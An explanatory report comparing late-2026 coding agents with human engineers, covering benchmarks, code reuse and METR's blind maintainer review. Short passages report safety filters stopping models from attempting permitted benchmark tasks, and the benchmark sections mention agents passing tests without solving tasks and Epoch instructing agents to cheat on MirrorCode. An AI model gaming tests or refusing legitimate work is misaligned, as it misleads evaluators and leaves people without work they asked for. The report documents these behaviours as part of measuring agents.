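# How well coding agents do software engineering compared with typical engineers, and where they still fall short

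## What coding agents do and what counts as good code

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase, or body of source code, by reading files, editing them and running commands until it has finished a task. The best-known coding agents are OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot's agent, Cursor and Devin. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) traces their development from autocomplete, which suggested the next few words, through assistants that wrote a whole function on request, to agents that take a bug report or a feature request and return a finished change for review. Of these tools, only agents can be compared with engineers, because engineers also produce finished changes. The result of the comparison depends a good deal on what counts as good code and which engineers the agents are compared with.

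### One task from start to finish

Suppose a public library's website runs on a few hundred Python files. Members who type their card number with a space, as in "2041 7788", cannot log in, so a librarian files an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of bug reports and requests. An engineer gives the issue to a coding agent.

A coding agent consists of a model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the software that does everything else. Bolin (2026) explains how this works in Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness puts the request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model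 again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, which may happen only after hundreds of calls.

In the library's case, the first call might search the codebase for the word "card". Several lines match, and the next call opens `login.py`, where the code looks up whatever the member typed, including spaces. The agent writes a short test that logs in with "2041 7788" and runs it. The test fails, which confirms the bug. The agent then edits `login.py` to remove everything except digits and runs all the project's tests. The new test passes, but an old one now fails because guest cards have numbers like "G1204" and the edit removes the G. The agent changes the edit to remove only spaces and hyphens and runs the tests again, and they all pass. It submits a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description. A maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, can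 then merge it, reject it or ask for something different.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same loop as three overlapping phases: gathering context, acting and verifying. It also describes a limit that matters for code reuse. A codebase is usually far larger than the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, so the agent works from the files its searches find. When the window fills, the harness replaces the conversation so far with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from early on. Anthropic therefore advises users to keep lasting rules in a project file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

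Model and harness are easy to confuse because companies sell them together. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of 2026 course slides, gives the current example of Claude Fable 5 as the model and Claude Code as the harness. A test score measures how well the two work together. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a well-known coding benchmark, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models did significantly better after a February 2026 upgrade to the harness, the test environments and the token limits.

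An agent's work often continues after it opens a pull request. In a typical case from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a maintainer assigns an issue to GitHub Copilot, the agent opens a pull request, a human reviewer comments, and the agent responds with another edit. When the paper was written, some agents could not respond to review comments. Agents also differ in how they get tasks. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Copilot starts from an issue that a maintainer has assigned, while Devin can explore a codebase and pick out tasks through Slack or a web page.

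### Kinds of engineering work

Many projects label changes using a shared scheme called Conventional Commits, and researchers have borrowed its labels. Li and Hassan's team used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to sort pull requests from popular public projects into these categories. The table shows the percentage of each group's pull requests in the main categories, using data up to June 2025.

| Kind of work | What the change does | Humans | Codex | Devin | Copilot |
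|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | adds something the program could not do | 29.4 | 28.4 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| Bug fix | corrects wrong behaviour | 26.9 | 27.2 | 27.4 | 42.2 |
| Documentation | explains the program to its users or developers | 7.8 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| Refactoring | restructures code without changing what it does | 5.6 | 7.1 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| Tests | adds or repairs automated checks | 2.8 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
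| Performance | makes the program faster or lighter | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Upkeep | maintains build files, automation and routine matters | 23.6 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 6.7 |

The columns differ too much for a direct comparison of overall acceptance rates. Documentation makes up nearly three times as large a share of the work for Codex as for humans, and it is easier to get accepted than a new feature, so an overall acceptance rate partly reflects what people chose to delegate. The mix also varies by sample. In a later and larger collection, *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports 14,450 features (43%) and 8,106 bug fixes (24%) among 33,549 agent pull requests.

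This scheme has no separate label for two important kinds of work, migration and design. A migration moves code to another language, framework or library version. The new program should behave the same way as the old one, so the old one serves as a specification and the result is unusually easy to check. Design is the choice of which parts a program has, what each is responsible for and how they depend on one another. It seldom gets its own pull request and instead happens as part of features and refactorings. Even fixing the library's small bug involves some design, because somebody has to choose which file should hold the rule for reading card numbers.

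### Correct code and good code

Code is functionally correct if it does what was requested. A change should also not break anything that already worked, and a change that does has caused a regression. The agent's digits-only edit caused a regression, which the agent fixed only because someone had already written a test for guest cards. Without that test, the agent would have put the edit in the pull request without noticing the problem.

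Quality covers everything about the code that the program's users cannot see today. The central idea is maintainability, which is how easily engineers can understand, change and extend the code later. A poorly written change that meets today's need creates technical debt, the extra work it will cause in future. Opinions on style vary a lot, but *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, on John D. Cook's blog, lists principles that engineers broadly agree on: avoiding very large functions, duplicated code, undisciplined growth in features, and needlessly deep chains of function calls.

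A 2026 study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, illustrates this distinction. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, four maintainers reviewed agents' changes to their own projects and gave a main reason whenever they asked for revisions. They could say that the change failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was poor-quality code, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Automated tests can catch the first two faults but not the third, because verbose code can produce the same output as tidy code.

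Tests, too, are an imperfect measure of correctness. They miss faults that nobody thought to test for, and they sometimes fail correct code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests import a function by a specific name, so valid solutions without that name crash before they can be checked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that this happens because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

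### Reuse and the four types of clone

Code reuse means calling or extending code that already exists instead of writing it again. Suppose the library's registration page already contains a function that tidies card numbers, but the agent writes its own function without ever opening that file.

```python
# registration.py, already in the codebase
def normalize_card(text):
    result = ""
    for ch in text:
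        if ch not in " -":
            result += ch
    return result

# login.py, added by the agent
def clean_card_number(raw):
    return raw.replace(" ", "").replace("-", "")
```

Both functions remove spaces and hyphens and return the same result for any text. Every test passes, and the agent's version is arguably nicer. A year later, the library prints new cards with a slash in the number, and an engineer updates `normalize_card` to handle the slash. New members can register but can't log in, because the engineer didn't know there was a second copy of the rule.

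Researchers call such repeated code a clone, and sort clones into four types. The definitions in Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, are still in use, and Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, give almost the same ones:

- Type 1: identical code, apart from spacing, layout and comments.
- Type 2: the same structure with different names, data types or fixed values.
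- Type 3: a copy in which somebody has also added, removed or altered statements.
- Type 4: code that does the same job in a different way, also known as a semantic clone.

The two card functions are semantic clones. Roy and Cordy give the example of two functions that compute a factorial, one by multiplying in a loop and the other by calling itself. They rank semantic clones as the hardest type to detect, and Xu and colleagues show that detecting them is still a problem. Xu's team rewrote code without changing its behaviour, for instance turning `a < b` into `b > a`, and checked whether detection tools still recognised the clones. They looked at 25 combinations of tool and dataset that had scored above 90% on F1, which drops both when a tool misses real clones and when it reports false ones. With all the rewrites applied together, 21 of the 25 lost at least ten percentage points. Any count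 of semantic clones in agents' code therefore depends heavily on the tool used. Human judgement isn't a firm reference point either, since Roy and Cordy cite an experiment in which three experts disagreed on more than 60% of the clones that a tool had reported.

This matters for agents because their duplicates may be of a different type from people's. A person in a hurry copies and pastes, which leaves a Type 1 or Type 2 clone that simple tools can find. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Code, Less Reuse* that a language model will tend to leave semantic clones instead, because it generates code afresh from probabilities. This premise motivates their measurements, but they do not test it directly by sorting clones into types. It fits how the loop works, since an agent that has not read the existing function cannot copy it.

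Duplication is common in human code and is not always a mistake. Roy and Cordy report estimates that 5% to 20% of the code in typical systems is duplicated. They also describe engineers duplicating code on purpose, such as starting a driver for new hardware from the driver for a similar device because they expect the two to diverge. In large financial systems, leaving duplicated code alone can be safer than changing working code to remove it. Agents should therefore be judged on whether they duplicate code more than people do, and with less reason.

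### Which engineer is the average one

Studies rarely compare agents directly with the average engineer. Instead, they use one of three stand-ins, and the choice greatly affects the result.

One baseline is the human patch that a project merged. SWE-bench, a set of tasks made from real issues on the code-hosting site GitHub, uses this baseline. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and ran without errors. The agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase from before the fix. Hidden tests then grade its change. At least one test failed before the human patch and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that old behaviour still works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened by hand, but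 Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of them are still faulty.

The human patch scores 100% on SWE-bench because the tests came with it, so an agent's score of 80% does not mean it has 80% of an engineer's ability. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a second engineer would pass with the same issue text and one attempt. METR also points out that human developers mostly revise their work after feedback before it is merged, while the agents in its study had a single try.

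Another stand-in for typical engineers is the people who contribute to the same projects as the agents. The main source is AIDev, a dataset of public pull requests on GitHub. Its 2026 version holds 932,791 pull requests made up to 1 August 2025 by the five agents named at the start of this section. It also has a smaller selection of 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares this selection with 6,618 human pull requests. AIDev covers real work at a scale no benchmark approaches, but nobody assigned the tasks at random, and all the agent pull requests come from models that are now more than a year old. The selection is also uneven, with 21,799 pull requests from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code. The human pull requests may also include some agent-written work, because the researchers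 recognised agents by traces such as account names, branch names and credit lines, and counted pull requests without such traces as human.

The remaining stand-in is an expert maintainer's judgement of whether a change is mergeable, meaning good enough to accept as it stands. It is the only one of the three that measures quality directly, and it is stricter than ordinary practice. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that their projects had already merged, while in the first AIDev paper, Li and colleagues found no explicit review on 75.3% of human pull requests to popular projects. The library agent's change would pass any test built from the issue, and most colleagues would probably approve it, but a maintainer who remembered `normalize_card` would send it back.

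None of these groups is a sample of ordinary employed engineers, most of whom work under deadlines on private code they know well, for colleagues whose standards vary. Contributors to a project like scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library and one of the three projects in METR's study, are probably stronger than the average employed engineer, though no source here measures by how much. A direct test would give the same tasks to agents and to a random sample of working engineers, let both revise after feedback, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing who wrote them.

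## Results on tasks graded by automated tests

Many of the scores that companies publish for coding agents come from benchmarks that count a solution as correct if it passes hidden automated tests. In late 2026, the best agents pass nearly all of these tests on small, clearly described tasks. They can also rebuild programs of many thousands of lines when they have a precise record of what each program should do. They do much worse on private company code. In a September 2026 benchmark of such code, the best agent succeeded in fewer than four out of ten attempts.

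### How test grading works

Suppose a researcher turns the library's login bug into a task like those in SWE-bench. The researcher runs two groups of hidden tests on the agent's finished code. The first group must change from failing to passing, like a test that logs in with "2041 7788", and the second must keep passing, like a test that logs in with guest card "G1204". The solution counts only if every test passes. The agent's first edit, which removed everything except digits, would fix the reported bug but score zero, the same as no edit, because it would break guest cards.

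An agent could also pass without solving the task, so benchmark operators take precautions. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off network access and deletes any version history from after the date of the issue, because that history contains the human fix. It also tells the model not to change the tests. Epoch AI grades with the original tests, so a model that sensibly renamed a function and updated the tests to match would fail.

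An agent's score can depend heavily on which tests have to pass. On SlopCodeBench, agents take a program through a series of checkpoints. Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 69% when only the core tests have to pass and 16% under the strictest standard.

Test grading misses duplicated code such as the agent's `clean_card_number` function. It also suits some kinds of engineering work better than others. It works well for migration, because the new program's output can be checked against the old program's. For performance work, the grader must time the code as well as test it. For test writing, a grader can run the agent's new tests on code with a known bug and again on the repaired code, but this only shows whether the tests catch that one bug. Refactoring is hard to grade with tests because it should leave behaviour unchanged, so an agent that does nothing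 passes every test. Code review produces comments, which can't be run and tested like code. A high score on bug fixes is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent refactors or reviews code.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, was the standard measure for about two years but is now outdated. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) reported scores of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for its Claude Opus 4.8. Perhaps 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, so a score of 95% leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. The faults remain even though 93 developers screened the tasks by hand, with three checking each one, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their published fixes in training.

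Researchers still use the benchmark as an example of short, simple work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (October 2026), a paper on splitting a task among several agents, includes it for comparison with four benchmarks that have much longer tasks. The most demanding of the four, LoopsBench, involves writing 26,800 lines of code and can cost $11,354 to run once.

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from public and private codebases. Leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks, using an automated filter that flagged 286 as suspicious. Agents built on Codex investigated each flagged task, running the tests and reading nearby code to see whether a solver could have worked out missing details. After a researcher checked the agents' findings, 200 tasks were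 counted as broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit sorted the faults into four kinds, which are easy to picture in the library's codebase:

- Overly strict tests: the tests require a function called `clean_card_number`, although the issue never mentions that name.
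- Underspecified prompts: the tests also expect the login page to accept slashes, and nothing in the issue or the codebase suggests this.
- Low-coverage tests: the only test uses "2041 7788", so a fix that handles a single space passes even if two spaces still cause an error.
- Misleading prompts: the issue tells the agent to reject cards with hyphens, while the tests require the page to accept them.

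The first two faults cause good solutions to fail, while the third lets bad ones pass. Weak tests are easy to overlook. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

These faults can raise agents' scores as well as lower them. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of it. Weak tests could account for most of those passes. For the rest, the model would have had to guess details that the prompt left out, or remember them from the published fix. The rise from 23.3% is still good evidence of progress, since the tasks and their faults stayed the same.

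### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has much larger tasks and a cleaner way of grading them. The agent has to recreate an entire command-line program using its documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. It can try any input on that copy and write code that produces the same output. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics.

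Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original. The agent can run the visible tests without limit, but on average 34% of the tests stay hidden, so an agent that only stores the known answers in a table will fail. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as solved only if all the tests pass, and a separate system with no copy of the original program does the grading, so the agent's code cannot call the original. Epoch also instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current setup.

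In one example from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. This took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 working hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, which makes the agent about 6 to 49 times faster. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but they missed one unusual case in a command for editing dates, so they don't count as solutions under Epoch's rule.

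When Epoch launched the benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led by solving 56% of tasks (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). According to The Decoder, leading models from a year earlier would have solved only about 30%, and only simpler programs such as a calendar utility. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5, so 56% probably understates what agents can do now. Epoch's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses different limits on time and tokens, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the original paper.

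Agents score higher on ProgramBench, another benchmark that requires them to write a lot of code. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% and Opus 4.8 between 79% and 88%. Most engineers can't use Mythos 5, and the safety filters on Fable 5, the version they can use, block the benchmark's tasks.

The MirrorCode result is impressive, but it has limits as a general comparison with engineers. No engineer rebuilt gotree under the same conditions, so the wide range of 2 to 17 weeks is an informed guess. The original programs are also public, so models may have seen their source code in training. Epoch screened for this and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they seemed to remember. Memory therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

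A reader commenting on Epoch's newsletter raises a different objection, that the target programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little architecture, so an agent can build them one small piece at a time. Epoch says the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program because it has no source code to translate piece by piece. These points can both be true, because the agent needs some structure, but any structure that produces the right output passes, including one that no engineer would want to maintain. The agent in MirrorCode also has an unusually complete specification, because it can run the original program to see how it treats an odd input. An engineer who has the same question about a new feature usually has to ask someone.

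### Small tasks in a familiar framework

The website of Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building web applications, regularly publishes a comparison of coding agents. Each of 17 models gets three attempts at each of 21 small tasks in a web-publishing application called Writebook, and hidden checks grade the results. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%, in the September 2026 round. A typical run took 5.4 minutes and cost a little over a dollar.

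Three of Fable 5.1's five failures were on one task, which it never solved. On the other 20 tasks, it succeeded in 58 of 60 runs. Claude Opus 5 also succeeded in 58 runs and never solved that task either. The weakest of the 17 models scored 65%, and GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached 83% at five cents a run. Kryukov and Petrov say it is getting harder to tell the models apart with these tasks, and they are preparing larger ones.

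They also measured whether agents reuse existing code. Each task has a particular Rails function that an ideal solution would call, though a hand-written replacement may still pass the checks. Fable 5.1 came up with the right function unprompted in 26 of its 63 runs (41%), the best result of any model so far. It came across the function in the output of its commands in 9 more. In the remaining 28 runs, it either passed over the function or wrote its own substitute. Only five runs failed the checks, so at least 23 of those 28 passed. An agent can therefore get a nearly perfect score on tasks this small, in a framework this well known, while often missing code that already exists.

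### The software engineering index and the newest models

A single benchmark can favour one company's models by accident, so Epoch also combines results from many of them. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method, which adapts the group's general index of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. The formula for a model *m* on a benchmark *b* is:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

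Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases. If C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Epoch takes D and α from the general index, then chooses the value of C that brings the predicted scores closest to the model's actual scores on software engineering benchmarks alone. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

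Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Fable 5.1 scores 167 on this index and GPT-6 Astra scores 164. On the general index, Astra leads with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. This fits the finding in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) that most generations of Claude had done better on software than their general scores would predict.

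This result seems at odds with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which called the model state-of-the-art in software engineering at its launch. OpenAI did report a large gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out from a command line, where Astra scored 57.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% (The Next Web, 2026). The three-point difference on the index is small, less than a sixth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and a different choice of benchmarks could easily change which model leads.

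The index cannot show how agents compare with engineers because it measures a task's difficulty by how other AI models perform on it. A task that is hard for every model counts as difficult even if every engineer would find it easy. The index also cannot show whether software skills have improved faster than other skills, because Epoch scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, were tested on GDPx, a hard new benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its 206 tasks cover software engineering and ten other fields, including law, finance and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports overall scores of 19.3% for Astra and 16.4% for Fable. These scores are a poor guide to coding ability because most of the tasks don't involve coding, and safety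 filters sometimes stop both models from attempting the biology and cybersecurity tasks. The paper's summary describes Astra as bad at software engineering despite its higher score, and Lee found the same of the previous version.

### Private company code

*Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports very different results. Specific Labs licensed private codebases from working businesses, including an events app with more than 200,000 users and a finance platform that has processed more than 100,000 bank statements. It chose ten tasks of the kind those businesses' engineers work on. Eight agents attempted each task eight times, for 640 runs in all, and each model used its own company's harness where there was one. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest success rate, at 38.8% (31 of 80 runs), followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 33.8%.

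Five of the models also took part in the Rails comparison, which makes the drop easy to see.

| Model | Rails tasks, % of runs solved | Real-SWE, % of runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 38.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 90 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 | 16.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83 | 23.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 79 | 28.8 |

All five models' scores fell by at least 50 percentage points. Fable 5.1 kept its rank, but the order of the others changed. GLM 5.3 has the lowest Rails score of the five but the second-highest Real-SWE score.

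Ten tasks is a small sample, and running each one eight times doesn't fully make up for that. In the extreme case, a model would solve each task either every time or never, so the 80 runs would give only ten separate results. The standard error on a score of 38.8% would then be √(0.388 × 0.612 / 10), or about 15 percentage points, and a rough 95% range would run from 9% to 69%. That range is too wide to rank the models reliably, but even its top is well below 92%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, this calculation assumes a random choice of tasks, and Specific Labs picked its codebases partly for their demanding workloads.

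Vague prompts may also lower GPT-6 Astra's score, but they can't be the main reason for its 33.8% if Specific Labs has judged its own prompts fairly. Specific Labs says they are slightly underspecified, about as much as those in two other benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. GPT-6 Astra scores far higher on both, with 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1 and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to OpenAI figures reported by InfoQ (2026).

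Unfamiliar code probably matters more. Models have seen a great deal of public Rails code in training but are unlikely to have seen any of these companies' code, so they have to learn each company's conventions from the files they open during the task. A new employee would face the same problem, but the company's existing engineers have had months to learn those conventions. The MirrorCode results give some reason for caution about this explanation, because agents sometimes succeeded on programs they didn't remember and failed on ones they did.

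The best explanation is probably the number of business rules a solution has to get right at once. One task begins with the complaint that a company's invoices are all going out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a price from an outside tax service, and some collect nothing. Exempt customers never pay tax. The agent's code must contact either the test or the live version of the tax service, depending on the business's account, and send it both addresses, the items and the product category. If the service refuses an address, the code must report the problem and still issue the invoice. Each invoice must show the rate, tax and total, and invoices between European parties also need both VAT numbers. Once a customer has paid, the code must file the sale with the tax service under the right invoice number.

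That is about eight requirements. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, would meet all eight only 43% of the time. A resolution rate of 38.8% is therefore compatible with work that is mostly right. Such work could still cause a company to send out wrong invoices, but an engineer might be able to finish it quickly.

Real-SWE's results can't fully separate these causes, because its tasks combine private code, many rules and brief prompts. Specific Labs could learn more by rerunning the same tasks with every business rule written into the prompt. If scores rose to Rails levels, the problem would be discovering the rules, and if they stayed low, it would be carrying them out. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) suggests the problem is discovery, since in the company's experience with its agent Devin, models struggle to infer what users want and to respect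 unstated constraints.

### From pass rates to a comparison with engineers

A high pass rate is good evidence that an agent can find the relevant code and change it to behave as specified. On small tasks with a clear specification, late-2026 agents do this in minutes for about a dollar, and few engineers could work as quickly. Agents are probably also much faster at rebuilding a program whose behaviour is fully known, even if Epoch's estimate of the human time is several times too high. On both kinds of work, agents probably at least match an average engineer in producing correct behaviour.

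This is still a judgement, because the leaderboards for the Rails tasks and Real-SWE list only models. An average engineer might also score well below 100% on Real-SWE with one attempt, no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. Without engineers' scores, we can't conclude from 38.8% on Real-SWE that agents are worse than engineers, or from 92% on the Rails tasks that they are better.

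In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is a research organisation, not a software company, so the result is only indirect evidence about engineering. But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of Epoch's general index at the time, which shows that models with high benchmark scores can still fall well short of a job's requirements.

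A pass rate is least useful for judging whether anyone would want to keep the code. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from Snorkel AI, grades the same solutions with and without a judgement of taste and design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than Fable 5 on the basic measure (56.8% against 46.5%), but far fewer when taste and design were included (15.9% against 29.1%).

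## Maintainers review agents' changes without knowing the author

In a study METR published in March 2026, four project maintainers reviewed code changes without being told whether a person or an agent had written them. They accepted roughly 39% of the agents' changes that had passed the hidden tests, compared with 68% of human changes that their projects had already merged. The agents ran on models from mid-2024 to September 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable review of 2026 models.

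### How the review worked

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one of pytest, which runs tests for Python programs. These projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified (44 from Sphinx, 32 from scikit-learn and 19 from pytest, according to a breakdown by Willison). The agents' patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

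The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects as they were before each fix. They either accepted a patch or asked for changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 seem to be failing patches reviewed as a check. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches.

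If the library's login fix had been in the study, a maintainer would have seen the new `clean_card_number` function and decided whether to merge the patch. The maintainer would have known that the patch passed its tests, but not whether a colleague or Claude wrote it.

Hiding the author matters because reviewers are more suspicious of AI-generated changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed the project's automated checks. For refactorings, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-generated code than human code, and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation, so the effect of authorship alone is probably smaller.

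The blind review also improved on an earlier METR study. In that study, *Research Update* (2025), METR's own staff reviewed agents' work on 18 tasks from two large public projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the patches the staff reviewed by hand could be merged without changes. Those tasks were much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

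### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers rated 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the ones they rejected were probably close to acceptable. Reviewers often disagree about the last few details, and a project's standards can change over the years.

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the human baseline of 68%, the share of human patches that maintainers accepted. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

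After this adjustment, agents' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures are enough to estimate the averages behind them. If *t* is the average test score and *a* is the average unadjusted acceptance rate, then:

t − a = 34.9

t − a / 0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives a test score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Out of 100 attempts, an average agent in the study produced about 58 patches that passed the tests and about 23 that a maintainer would merge. The 39% figure is the ratio of 23 to 58.

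The adjustment also explains why descriptions of the result differ. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the rejection rate for test-passing patches at between half and two-thirds before adjustment, depending on the model. METR's summary is that roughly half would not be merged even after adjustment. The averages above suggest about 42%, because 39% is 58% of the human baseline.

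The baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches, and METR does not include this uncertainty in its error bars. A rough 95% range for the human acceptance rate is 55% to 81%. The average gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance would persist across that range, growing from about 16 points at the low end to about 30 at the high end.

Strictness about final details can't explain the whole gap either. When METR counted as a success every patch rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. That implies a success rate of about 34% for agents and roughly 85% for the human patches.

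METR's adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, which covered just 19 issues, so that result might reflect one strict reviewer or an unusual set of tasks.

### Why maintainers rejected patches

METR sorted the rejections by main reason into core failures (the change didn't solve the problem), damage to other code, and poor code quality. A few had no recorded reason.

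The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches.
- Claude Opus 4 had about the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It failed the tests less often, but many of its additional passing patches were rejected for poor quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.
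- GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

Maintainers gave only one main reason for each rejection, so a rise in quality rejections doesn't necessarily mean the code got worse. A patch with a serious bug and messy code would probably count as a core failure. If a newer model avoids the bug but still writes messy code, its patch counts as a quality rejection instead. The change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 might be this kind of progress, which wouldn't show up in the acceptance rate.

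Core failures were fairly common even in patches that had passed tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that they made up a meaningful share of the rejections. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (mustaphah, 2026), a Hacker News discussion of the study, the commenter kqr estimated that about a quarter of the test-passing patches did not solve the problem. These failures are evidence of weak tests as well as weak agents, and better tests would catch some of them without human review.

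Rejections over code quality are easier to dispute. Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that good or bad style is a matter of the maintainer's opinion. One commenter in the discussion mustaphah started thought that rejecting a patch over a comment in the code was pedantic enough to weaken the findings. These objections have some merit, but the same maintainers applied their opinions to the human patches and still accepted far more of them. Personal taste would explain the difference only if it counted against agents in particular. That is possible, since maintainers may be used to how their project's human contributors write, but an agent's unfamiliar style would also create real work for them.

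### Agents' first drafts and engineers' finished work

The comparison's main limit is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, so the study mostly compares their first drafts with engineers' finished work. An average engineer's first draft would probably also do worse than 68%, but nobody measured how much worse. METR says it is not claiming that agents can't pass review, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

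The blinding was also imperfect. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised old human patches from their project's history, or guessed from a patch's style that an agent had written it. In one example review it published, a maintainer complained about what looked like a useless "AI slop" comment, so at least one reviewer probably guessed. Such guesses would tend to lower the agents' acceptance rate, given how reviewers respond to code they know is AI-generated.

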